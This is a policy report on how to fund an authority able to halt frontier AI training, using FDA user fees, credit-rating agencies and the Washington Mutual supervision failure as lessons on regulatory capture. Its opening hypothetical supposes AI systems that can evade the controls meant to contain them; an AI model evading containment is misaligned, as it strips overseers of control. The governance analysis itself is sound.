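# How to Fund a Regulator That Could Halt AI Development: Lessons from FDA User Fees and Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings

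## How regulators are paid and what a body able to halt AI would do

A regulator's money may come from taxpayers, the companies it supervises, or both, and whoever supplies it may gain some influence over the regulator's decisions. This problem is old in medicine and finance. It has recently come up in artificial intelligence, where several proposals would create a body able to order companies to stop work.

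Suppose that the four companies training the world's most capable AI models pay the whole budget of the body that tests those models. The body's engineers find that the newest systems from all four can evade the controls meant to contain them, and recommend that training stop until someone has a remedy. If the board orders the halt, it shuts down the main business of all its funders at once, and next year's budget depends on their ability and willingness to pay. If it doesn't, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the board thought the evidence was too weak or wanted to protect its funding. This scenario is plausible, since in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would get most of its money from industry and could coordinate a slowdown, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

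### What a pause authority would do

A pause authority is a body with the power to order frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to stop training or releasing them. None exists as of December 2026. The nearest precedent dates from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict access to its new model Fable. This was the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The government used export controls, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That order covered only access to finished models, whereas a pause authority could also stop the training of new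 ones. It would need settled rules for who decides and on what evidence. Congress has not set such rules, and at the end of November 2026 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) described US legislation on AI as largely stalled.

The proposals differ in how much such a body would stop. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The sponsors' summary lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison but no source of funding for the agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls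 a stop or pause to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he too wants a law that slows the frontier. According to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei's outline would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release when a model's capabilities outrun its safeguards. Either agency would be a pause authority, though Amodei's would order a halt only in response to what testers find in a particular model, instead of starting with one as the bill does.

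Four things would take most of the money: technical staff, secure testing, inspections and court cases.

A pause authority's staff must be able to run experiments on systems that only a handful of companies know how to build, and to interpret the results. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts in US government agencies, expect people with this skill to be the scarcest resource because the expertise is concentrated in private companies. The authority would therefore compete for employees with the firms it oversees. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for a period of service, as do the intelligence services, which face the same pay gap.

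Testing needs a great deal of computing power, and the tests have to be replaced regularly. Once most models score near the maximum on a test, it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. Hassabis suggests revising the set perhaps every quarter. Security adds to the cost. A body with early access to every leading company's unreleased models would be, as Nguyen and colleagues put it, one of the world's highest-value targets for espionage, and some of its findings, such as a working method of attack, would have to be kept secret. Even a well-funded authority could have nothing to examine if it lacked a legal right of entry, because companies currently grant outside testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement.

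Inspections matter most after an order to stop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that during a halt under an international agreement, developers could keep serving existing models to customers while giving up research on stronger ones. Data centres would stay busy, so inspectors would have to establish what the machines are computing rather than just check that they are off. A related plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows some medium-scale training and has inspectors confirm that it uses only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

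The work could be fairly narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest computing clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips or racks and look for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and it notes that the agency had no standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding. All three plans concern agreements between states, but a national authority would have the same task within its own borders. If an inspectorate takes years to build, it needs funding well before anyone orders a halt.

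The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argues that any power to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosures and judicial review. A company ordered to stop its main line of business would almost certainly seek that review, and it could afford excellent lawyers. The authority would need its own lawyers, expert witnesses, and test records that hold up under cross-examination. If the authority couldn't pay for a long case, it would have a reason to avoid starting one.

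### The ways of paying an overseer

Overseers get their money in five main ways:

- An appropriation is money that a legislature votes to an agency from general taxation, usually each year. For the 2006 fiscal year the US Congress appropriated $297.7 million to the drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.
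- A user fee is a charge that a company pays a regulator for a service, such as the review of an application. Fees from drug companies made up the other $219.8 million of the same centre's 2006 budget, or 42.5 per cent of the total.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, and a company owes it whether or not it asks for anything. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, charges each bank a regular assessment that rises with the bank's size.
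- Membership dues are what firms pay to a private body that they belong to. US brokerage firms pay them to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokers under the eye of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.
- Issuer-pays is the arrangement in which the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest credit rating agencies, have worked this way since the 1970s.

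The FDA figures come from the National Academies' *Resources for the Drug Safety System*, a chapter by an expert committee that examined the agency's oversight of drugs. They show that one office can readily run on two kinds of money. The committee also noted that you can't tell much about a charge's effect from its name. Some American user fees go straight to the Treasury, while others go to the agency that collects them and replace appropriations. An agency has a direct stake in how much companies pay only if it keeps the fees.

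Dues can also be either compulsory or voluntary. A firm that deals in securities with the American public must generally belong to FINRA, so for most brokers the dues work much like a levy. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces that industry's rules, often under government supervision. If membership is voluntary, an unhappy member can leave and stop paying. An authority with four members paying equal dues would then lose a quarter of its budget.

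The five arrangements also differ in whether funding depends on a company requesting a service. A drug company pays a review fee because it wants a decision, and a bond issuer hires a rater because it wants a rating. A fee for service can pay for testing AI models before release, but it suits the rest of a pause authority's work badly because no company would apply for an order to stop. Appropriations and levies provide money whether or not a company requests anything.

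### Regulatory capture and the place of money in it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In a classic 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation and turn it to their own benefit. For instance, established companies may welcome a strict licensing rule because it keeps out new competitors. Later scholars also applied the term to the opposite failure, in which rules stay weak or nobody enforces them.

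Both versions appear in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which applies the idea to AI. Under its definition, capture requires both a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and industry influence that brought the outcome about. Industry funding is therefore not capture in itself. Someone who alleges capture through money has to show that the regulator decided badly and would have decided better with another source of income, which is hard to prove.

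The four companies funding a pause authority might persuade it never to order a halt. Or, as in Stigler's account of regulation, they might be content with an authority that halts a fifth company just as it catches up with them. A record of halts would therefore not by itself prove that the authority is independent.

Wei and colleagues listed 15 mechanisms of influence and asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society which of them AI companies use in the United States. Agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems policymakers talk about and by what measures, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Information management came up in nine, since companies know far more about their models than officials do and can choose what to release. The list also includes lawsuits that obstruct enforcement and the "revolving door", through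 which officials take jobs in industry and industry employees move into government. The counts reflect what informed people outside the companies believe is happening and do not measure how often any of it changed a decision.

Wei and colleagues' list of 15 does not include the regulator's own funding. The closest entry is "private regulator capture", meaning industry influence over auditors and standards bodies, for which they propose funding independent of industry. A government agency's budget would fit best in their group of incentives, beside campaign donations and the prospect of a job, because it changes what the regulator stands to gain or lose by a decision. Unlike a donation or a job, which rewards a person, a budget keeps a whole institution going, so an official who would never take a gift may still worry about colleagues' salaries.

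Funding also affects the other channels. An agency that pays badly loses staff to the companies, and one that cannot run its own tests must rely on the companies' tests. Wei and colleagues list a regulator's lack of enforcement funds as a possible outcome of capture. Refusing industry money therefore offers no protection if the legislature provides too little. The National Academies committee similarly observed that the drug industry has a powerful influence on politics and regulation whether or not it pays for the agency.

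### Why the evidence comes from drugs and bonds

Arguments about industry funding draw mainly on two cases, each of which resembles part of the problem. The FDA can keep a product off the market, and it has taken fees from drug companies since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Researchers can compare its decisions before and after the fees began. The credit rating agencies earned their income from the firms whose bonds they rated, and their high ratings of mortgage securities collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues call issuer-paid ratings the closest analogy to AI companies that fund their own evaluators.

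The two are different kinds of institution, however. The FDA is a government agency, and when it refuses a drug, the company may not legally sell that drug in the United States or seek approval from another agency there. The rating agencies were private firms with shareholders. A rating was legally an opinion, and an issuer was free to sell a bond with a poor rating or none. Ratings had force because American regulators used those from SEC-recognised agencies in rules on what money-market funds could hold and how much capital brokers needed. A low rating could therefore shut a bond out of much of its market, but an issuer that disliked one agency's rating could hire another agency.

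Whether the FDA or the rating agencies are the better guide depends on how the authority is designed. A federal agency that can block a training run would look more like the FDA, because developers could not take their business elsewhere and would have to press their case through Congress, the courts or the agency's own staff. A private body that companies set up for themselves would be closer to the rating agencies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Some designs combine the two. In Parekh's account of Amodei's outline, either government agencies or third parties with a government licence would test the models. If developers could pick among the licensed testers, the system would have the rating agencies' problem as well as the FDA's kind of power.

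Neither case fully matches the four-company example. The FDA refuses one drug at a time, while the rest of the industry keeps paying fees. A rating agency that downgraded one issuer's bonds still had its other customers. A pause authority would have very few payers and might have to act against all of them on the same day. The two cases are therefore a better guide to the everyday pressure of industry money than to what would happen to the authority's budget after a general halt.

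## How funding can influence a regulator's decision

A company that pays a regulator rarely needs to ask for a favour. If it can take its money elsewhere, or if the agency's budget is about to expire, officials can work out for themselves what a strict decision would cost them. Much of this pressure depends on the terms of payment, which a designer can choose. Five questions bring those terms out, and they apply to public money as well as to fees:

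1. Who pays?
2. Who chooses the assessor, meaning the person or body that tests the company?
3. Who sets the amount, and who renews it?
4. What may the regulator spend the money on?
5. Does the regulator's income fall after an adverse decision, one that goes against a company?

### How each kind of influence works

Who pays matters most when there are few payers, because each then supplies a large share of the budget. Fee funding itself is common, and half of all regulators are funded by fees alone, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD holds that no source of funding is right or wrong everywhere, but it advises people designing a regulator to look for circumstances that could compromise it, such as public ownership in the sector. A government that held shares in an AI developer would have its own reason to dislike a halt, even if taxpayers funded the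 regulator's whole budget.

A company that can choose its assessor can punish a strict one by leaving. It learns from published decisions or from other companies which assessor is the most lenient, and takes its payments there. The strict assessor then has to cut staff or relax its standards. Competing assessors see this happen, so after one or two departures companies don't need to make threats. Bond issuers could put credit raters under this kind of pressure before 2008.

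Companies that pay a regulator's fees can influence it when the fees come up for renewal, even if they can't take their business elsewhere. Suppose a pause authority's right to collect fees expires every five years. The authority will have to lay off staff unless the legislature renews that right, and the legislature will act faster if the companies support the bill. The companies can offer their support in return for shorter reviews or a narrower right of inspection. They don't have to mention a particular model, because the deal changes the rules for all later decisions. The FDA negotiates with drug companies on a five-year cycle like this. Public funding must be renewed too, usually every year, and companies can lobby over that as well. H.R. 850, a bill that the Congressional Research Service (2019) describes, would have sent most federal fees to the US Treasury and left Congress to fund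 the agencies directly. That would make an agency less dependent on those who pay its fees, but it would also make its whole budget subject to annual spending negotiations.

Restrictions on spending influence decisions less visibly. Companies may agree to pay for faster testing before release but not for inspections or court cases. The authority then hires testers, and managers judge them by how many reviews they finish on time. Because a missed deadline is obvious and a missed danger may never be discovered, testers who are short of time skip the slow experiments. As a result, the authority can approve models quickly but is poorly equipped to stop them.

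Finally, a strict decision can directly reduce the regulator's income. If developers pay a fee for each model they submit, an order to stop training new models also stops the fees, and the board can foresee this loss before it votes.

### A model of the decision to halt

These pressures can affect an honest regulator, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the regulator orders a halt whenever

p × H > C + w × B

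Here p is the chance that continued training will cause grave harm, H is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of halting to everyone outside the regulator, such as lost income and delayed research. B is the budget that the regulator loses by halting, and w is the weight it gives to that loss. A regulator that ignored its own finances would have w = 0. Dividing both sides by H gives the chance of harm above which the regulator will halt:

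p* = (C + w × B) / H

If H is 100 and C is 10, a regulator that gives no weight to its budget halts training once the chance of harm passes 10 per cent. If w × B is 5, the threshold rises to 15 per cent. The regulator still halts training at 30 per cent and permits it at 3 per cent. Its budget changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 10 and 15 per cent, so most of its decisions would look sound to a reviewer.

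If the harm is ten times as large and the other numbers are unchanged, the two thresholds are 1 and 1.5 per cent. The gap is only half a percentage point, but few testers could say with confidence whether a risk was 1.2 or 1.8 per cent. An official who would rather not halt could choose the lower figure without lying.

Some kinds of influence change p, the estimated danger, instead of B. Suppose careful tests would put the danger at 14 per cent, but the regulator relies on hurried tests that put it at 8 per cent. If its threshold for halting training is 10 per cent, it will let training continue even if it gives its budget no weight. A lenient assessor chosen by the company could have the same effect. Guaranteeing the regulator's income would not fix either problem.

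The model leaves out reputation, professional norms and fear of blame. Some engineers would refuse to soften a test result whatever the effect on the budget. If officials' fear of being blamed for a preventable disaster adds 50 to the harm side, the threshold becomes 15/(100 + 50), which is 10 per cent again, and the fear cancels the funding pressure. Fear of blame can also discourage a halt, because a successful one prevents the disaster that would have shown it was justified, and the public sees only the lost jobs. The model also treats the regulator as a single person, although in a real agency the testers estimate the danger and a board that has to balance the budget makes the decision.

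### When banks could choose their supervisor

US bank supervision is a test of what happens when payers can leave their regulator. A bank chooses its charter, or operating licence, which determines its supervisor. Before the 2008 crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with national charters. State agencies supervised banks with state charters, together with either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, also called savings and loan associations.

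The Office of Thrift Supervision received no appropriation from Congress and relied on assessments from thrifts. It collected these twice a year, based on the size, condition and complexity of each thrift's portfolio, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. If a thrift changed to another federal charter, its fees went to the new supervisor.

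Washington Mutual, a Seattle thrift with more than $300 billion in assets, was the largest institution that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw. In 2005 it decided to replace low-risk, fixed-rate mortgages with high-risk loans to sell in bulk on Wall Street. From 2005 to 2008, the fees it paid made up 12 to 15 per cent of the OTS budget, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (*Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*).

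The OTS recognised major problems at Washington Mutual from 2002 but relied on the bank to correct them voluntarily, according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. The bank promised corrections and failed to make them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the OTS took no enforcement action to compel them until the losses ran to billions of dollars, and that it at times impeded the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the fees made the relationship a "clear conflict of interest".

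Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter in 2007 and became a thrift. *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*, in National Mortgage News, reported that the company said it wanted a single primary regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) would oversee both the bank and its parent company. The economist Dean Baker says in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that Countrywide wanted less scrutiny of its lending. Countrywide may have had both motives, and its public explanation doesn't show which mattered more.

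There is better evidence that the OTS wanted such customers. In the Office of Thrift Supervision's *2007 Annual Report*, its director, John Reich, described how staff took a new information booth to industry conferences and talked with executives about "the value of the thrift charter". The law professor James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls the OTS perhaps the worst offender among the financial regulators and describes seemingly blatant efforts to attract fee-paying "customers". *Neglect and Inaction*, a paper from the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argues that both the OTS and the OCC hesitated to take any action that might drive a bank to another charter.

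The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) charged fees that depended partly on a thrift's condition, so finding that Washington Mutual was in worse shape would not by itself have reduced the agency's income. The OTS stood to lose the bank's fees if the bank left its supervision or collapsed. If the agency cared about its budget over ten years, it therefore had a financial reason to try to prevent a collapse by being strict. Its leniency makes financial sense only if officials were thinking about the next few budgets or did not expect the bank to fail.

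Congress abolished the OTS effective July 2011 and divided its powers, mainly between the OCC and the FDIC. The OCC is still funded by assessments on banks, so the reform removed one competitor for fees without ending fee funding. The OCC's 2025 schedule keeps a surcharge for banks that need more supervision, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks*. In the model, B can turn negative if such a bank stays with the OCC, because the supervisor earns more after a bad finding. This protects a strict supervisor, but a large enough surcharge would tempt it to find fault.

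### Other explanations for lenient supervision

The housing boom could have produced much the same record even if fees had no influence. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, dated the crisis from when house prices stopped rising and borrowers in trouble could no longer refinance (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010). Until then, a borrower who couldn't repay could usually take out a new loan, so risky mortgages produced few losses. An examiner who judged the danger from recent losses would have underestimated p however the agency was funded.

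Supervisors with other kinds of funding were lenient too. Kwak points out that all four federal banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements on complex mortgage products. Two of them, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, did not depend on charter fees. The SEC, whose budget Congress sets each year, let the big investment banks calculate their own capital needs with internal models. It gained new oversight powers in exchange but hardly used them. Public money evidently did not make the SEC strict, which weakens the argument that fees caused the crisis.

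The law also explains part of what happened. Thrifts had to hold most of their assets in mortgage lending, so those the OTS supervised were bound to suffer heavily when house prices fell, even if its examiners were no worse than others. The FDIC was only a backup supervisor at Washington Mutual and had to go through the OTS to examine the bank. But weak legal powers are a poor excuse for the OTS, which had enforcement tools and held off using them.

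Politics and staff members' personal incentives can also influence a supervisor. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a study of US commercial and savings banks, estimates that regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. Riskier banks lobby more and would normally be more likely to face action, and the study uses statistical methods meant to separate the effect of lobbying from such differences. *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* partly blames examiners' incentives, which rewarded patience with troubled banks, and proposes tying their pay to the long-term health of the banks they oversee.

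The OTS had a financial reason to please Washington Mutual, its largest fee payer, and it did not force the bank to correct problems that OTS examiners had found. It is impossible to observe how the OTS would have acted if it had been funded by appropriations, so how much of its leniency was due to fees remains unknown.

### What studies of bank examiners found

A better test would compare two supervisors of the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses a setting that allows this. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed by law, so a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient examiner.

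Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A downgrade can prevent a bank from expanding or merging, so banks have reason to resist one. Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then offset some of the federal downgrades by upgrading more often. The press article *Sumit Agarwal* reports that among state banks the Federal Reserve helped to supervise, the Federal Reserve made 76 per cent of the downgrades and the states made 24 per cent. For banks under the FDIC, the split was 65 to 35.

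In a 2012 version of the study, states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures and more problem banks, which suggests that the leniency affected the banks' health.

*Bank Supervision*, a research review by Hirtle and Kovner (2020), reports that the published study attributes the leniency of state regulators to their greater concern for the local economy and finds no sign that supervisors' self-interest, such as career plans, drove the results. The 2012 version had listed capture by the industry among its partial explanations. Fees could give state regulators a reason to be lenient, because state agencies generally charge the banks they license and lose those fees when a bank switches to a national charter. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not charge state banks for examinations. State regulators complained that two of the study's four researchers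 worked for the Federal Reserve system.

The rotation controls for differences between banks but not between agencies. State and federal examiners differ in staff, resources and political surroundings as well as funding, so the study can't show how much of the gap would disappear if states stopped charging fees. International comparisons have a similar problem. In *Financial governance of banking supervision*, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast looked at 90 bank supervisors and found that those inside central banks were more likely to have public funding, while separate financial authorities were more likely to be funded by a levy. Comparing levy-funded supervisors with publicly funded ones therefore partly means comparing separate authorities with central banks.

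Concern for the local economy matters for a pause authority regardless of who funds it, because in the model this concern raises C, the perceived cost of halting. A government that relied on AI companies for growth and tax revenue might set a high threshold for a halt even if the companies contributed nothing to the authority's budget.

Few studies focus on fee income. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, by the economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, does so using evidence from banking. The paper is unpublished, and Manela's own list of research, *Working papers*, puts it under "Not so working papers". A designer should not base a choice between fees and public money on it.

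Research on the revolving door gives some reason to doubt the simplest account of capture, in which supervisors trade leniency for jobs at banks. According to Hirtle and Kovner, a 2014 study that followed supervisors' careers found that moves between agencies and banks, in both directions, peaked when enforcement was intense. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, we would expect banks to hire more of them when enforcement was slack. The researchers concluded that banks were probably hiring people who understood the rules. However, this evidence concerns personal careers, and an examiner who does not want a bank job may still work for an agency that fears losing the bank's fees.

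### Signs of influence in practice

To detect such influence, an investigator has to look for patterns across many decisions and rule out other explanations. The table pairs each funding question with a pattern to check for.

| Funding question | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The largest payers receive milder orders than small payers with similar test results | Large companies fix problems faster |
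| Who chooses the assessor? | Companies change assessor soon after a bad result and then get a better one | The company repaired the fault, or the new assessor has more suitable skills |
| Who sets and renews the amount? | Orders become rarer in the months before renewal, or the authority loses a power in the bill that renews its funding | Fewer dangerous models appeared, or legislators opposed the power on its merits |
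| What may the regulator spend the money on? | Reviews speed up while inspections fall behind, and problems cluster in models approved just before a deadline | Inspectors are harder to recruit than reviewers |
| Does income fall after an adverse decision? | The board rejects more staff recommendations to halt when the authority's reserves are low | The board has good evidence that a halt would be unusually costly |

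Outsiders usually can't run these checks because much of the information about bank supervision is confidential and available only to researchers inside the agencies. The details of the OTS case became public after the bank had failed, when Senate investigators released internal documents. A pause authority could avoid that delay by recording the testers' recommendation separately from the board's decision and giving both to an outside auditor, along with each company's share of the budget at the time. The authority could publish versions of these records once the security risk had passed.

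## What drug companies pay the FDA and what they get in return

Drug companies pay the FDA fees under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), and in return the agency agrees to performance goals, such as finishing a certain share of reviews within a set time. The two sides negotiate new terms every five years, before Congress renews the law.

### Why the FDA gave up its resistance to fees

FDA officials opposed fees for more than thirty years. According to *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history Woodcock and Junod wrote from inside the agency, officials argued that taxpayers should pay for drug review because it protects the public. In a 1983 study, the FDA warned that it would come to depend on fees "for its very existence" and that companies paying large sums would gain influence over reviews. It also rejected fees for inspections. Inspectors did not visit on a regular schedule, so a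 firm inspected more often than its competitors might see the charge as a penalty. AI developers could make the same complaint if a pause authority billed them for each inspection.

Lack of money gradually weakened this resistance. From 1985, the Reagan administration regularly proposed fees to replace part of the FDA's appropriation. Congress refused each time and restored the money, sometimes so late that the FDA had already warned employees of possible layoffs.

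In the late 1980s, FDA drug reviews took 29 months on average, according to ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the US health department's policy office. It attributes the delays mainly to limited budgets. Woodcock and Junod also blame poor management and the companies. Applications could sit untouched for years, and some companies submitted them with blank pages where trial results would go later. Manufacturers were losing sales. People with AIDS were dying while they waited for treatments, and protesters carried tombstones to the FDA's headquarters.

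Gerald Mossinghoff, the head of the drug companies' trade association, helped end the stalemate. He had come from the Patent Office, which ran entirely on application fees. His association would support fees on four conditions: they had to add to the FDA's appropriation, pay only for the review of drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines), be reasonable in size, and come with a long-term commitment to change the review process. Fees made commercial sense for the companies because approval even one month sooner would save a company more than the fee. Senator Edward Kennedy had feared that fees would make the FDA beholden to the industry, but he came to see the delays as harmful and helped get the bill through Congress.

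Reviews became faster. The median time to approve a standard application fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14.8 months in 1997, while the FDA doubled its review staff. The extra reviewers were only part of the reason, because the agency also bought computers and appointed project managers. But FDA officials complained that companies hired away the best new reviewers at double the pay after about two years, just as they became productive.

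### How the fees work

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that for one that doesn't. The fee was $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians.

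Companies also pay an annual program fee of $416,857 for each approved prescription product, up to five products per application. Each strength of a medicine counts as a separate product, so a drug sold in five strengths costs its maker about $2.1 million a year.

The application fee is due on submission, whatever the FDA later decides. If the agency rejects the drug, the company can resubmit the application without paying again. Applications for rare-disease drugs are generally exempt, and a small business can ask for a waiver on its first application.

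The companies did not want Congress to cut public funding as their fees came in, so the law contains two conditions known as triggers. Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2002) describes them as they stood after the 1997 renewal:

- The FDA could collect fees only if its total appropriation for salaries and expenses was at least as large as in 1997, after adjustment for inflation.
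- The FDA had to spend at least as much of its appropriation on drug review as it had in 1997, with the same adjustment.

These triggers set a minimum for public funding, but they don't make it grow with the agency's workload. Though meant to protect the agency, they also make a small budget cut much more dangerous. Suppose a pause authority needed an appropriation of at least $100 million before it could collect another $100 million in fees. If its opponents got the appropriation cut to $99 million, it would lose all the fees as well, and its budget would fall from $200 million to $99 million.

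The law also restricts how the FDA can spend the money. In 2002, fees could pay for the factory inspection the FDA must carry out before approving a drug, but not for an extra inspection the company requested. ASPE lists general infrastructure among the costs that fees still may not cover. Woodcock and Junod report that FDA negotiators made sure the fees paid for things that benefited industry, because otherwise the money would have counted as an unauthorised tax.

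Annual charges were meant to steady the agency's income, because the number of applications varies from year to year. The 1992 design drew a third of fee revenue from applications and the rest from yearly charges on products and factories. But applications fell from 144 in 1999 to 104 in 2001, and more of them qualified for waivers. In 2001 the FDA collected $135 million in fees and spent $169.1 million. To cover the gap, it moved public money from other work into drug review, which slowed reviews of generic drugs. The 2002 renewal fixed the shortfall by allowing much higher fees.

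### How much of the budget comes from fees

User fees make up a larger share of the FDA's budget for human drugs than of its total budget, and people often confuse the two shares. In fiscal year 2022, fees provided 46 per cent of the agency's budget, or $2.9 billion of $6.2 billion. They provided 66 per cent of the human drugs programme's budget, according to ASPE. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* that the share for human drugs was over 70 per cent by fiscal year 2025.

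The share for the whole agency is lower partly because taxpayers fund almost all of its work on food. Neither figure measures PDUFA fees alone. The human drugs programme also receives fees from makers of generic drugs, and the agency total includes fees from tobacco and medical device companies. The human drugs figure is more relevant to whether money might influence drug approvals, but it covers more than the review of new drugs. This report has no equally recent figure for that review alone. In 2006, fees paid for more than half of drug review while they still made up less than half of the human drugs budget.

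### How the FDA and the companies renew the deal

The current version of the law, PDUFA VII, expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA can't collect prescription drug fees after that date unless Congress passes a new law. The next version, PDUFA VIII, would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

The process began with a public meeting in July 2025, and detailed talks with industry started that November. A steering committee oversaw separate groups on review before approval, safety after approval, manufacturing, nonprescription drugs and finance. *PDUFA VIII*, the FDA's record of the talks, lists 57 sessions with industry by 8 January 2026 and three with patients, consumer groups and other members of the public by 9 January.

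The finance group discussed the triggers, the FDA's operating reserve and what the agency called "fee loopholes". Companies therefore had a say in how large a reserve their regulator could keep. The bargaining could be very detailed. On 5 March 2026, for example, the FDA agreed to an industry proposal on the order of two fee adjustments, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

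The public had less opportunity to influence the terms. Ziaks and colleagues studied the minutes of 22 public meetings from the three previous renewals and concluded that the meetings were mainly listening sessions, while the FDA negotiated with industry in private. Of 54 attendees at the meetings for PDUFA VII, 45 had ties to the pharmaceutical industry. They may not all have been speaking for drug companies, because the ties included leadership roles and collaborations as well as financial relationships.

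At a meeting in April 2026, some participants objected that the proposed deal had no measures of public health outcomes, according to the FDA's summary (2026). They wanted to know whether the fees were producing safer drugs as well as faster reviews. Several also complained that independent researchers could not attend meetings between the FDA and industry about drugs already on sale. The agency confirmed in May that the negotiations were over.

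Negotiations between the FDA and industry produce a commitment letter, which sets out what the FDA will do in return for the fees. The agency published the proposed letter on 14 August 2026, held a public meeting on 16 September and took comments until 16 October. The two sides had settled the full text before the public saw it. The agenda in FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) lists agency officials and industry representatives presenting the proposals together.

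The FDA must now consider the comments, make any changes and send the package to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. That leaves Congress about eight and a half months to pass a law. An FDA official does not expect the November 2026 midterm elections to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. But Congress can leave renewal very late, as in 2022, when the president signed it on 30 September, the day the previous law expired.

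Congress can change the law that authorises the fees, but it has had little part in writing the performance goals. The Congressional Research Service reported that the FDA and industry agreed on the goals for the first three versions of the law without congressional involvement. The goals had no legal force, though the FDA held itself to them. When the law is close to expiring, a legislator who dislikes a goal has to weigh that objection against the risk of interrupting the agency's funding.

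### What each side would gain from PDUFA VIII

The companies would get more chances to fix problems before the FDA rules on a drug. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings about factories, one before a company applies and another after an inspection. The FDA would give priority to questions about the design of a drug's main trials. In some cases, it would have to explain why it was refusing a face-to-face meeting. An outside assessor would study how to reduce avoidable rejections and missed deadlines.

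Many of these terms respond to a complaint that the FDA too often rejects applications it later approves. *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, makes this complaint and says factory problems are a leading cause. A meeting that gets a factory repaired sooner could help patients as well as the company. But the assessor would look for avoidable rejections, and the April objections suggest that nothing in the deal gives equal attention to approvals the FDA should have refused.

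The FDA would get five more years of income. It could also extend a review deadline once, by three months, to deal with faults found at an inspection. Under a new fee, a company that won approval for a rare-disease drug without paying an application fee would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval for a more common condition.

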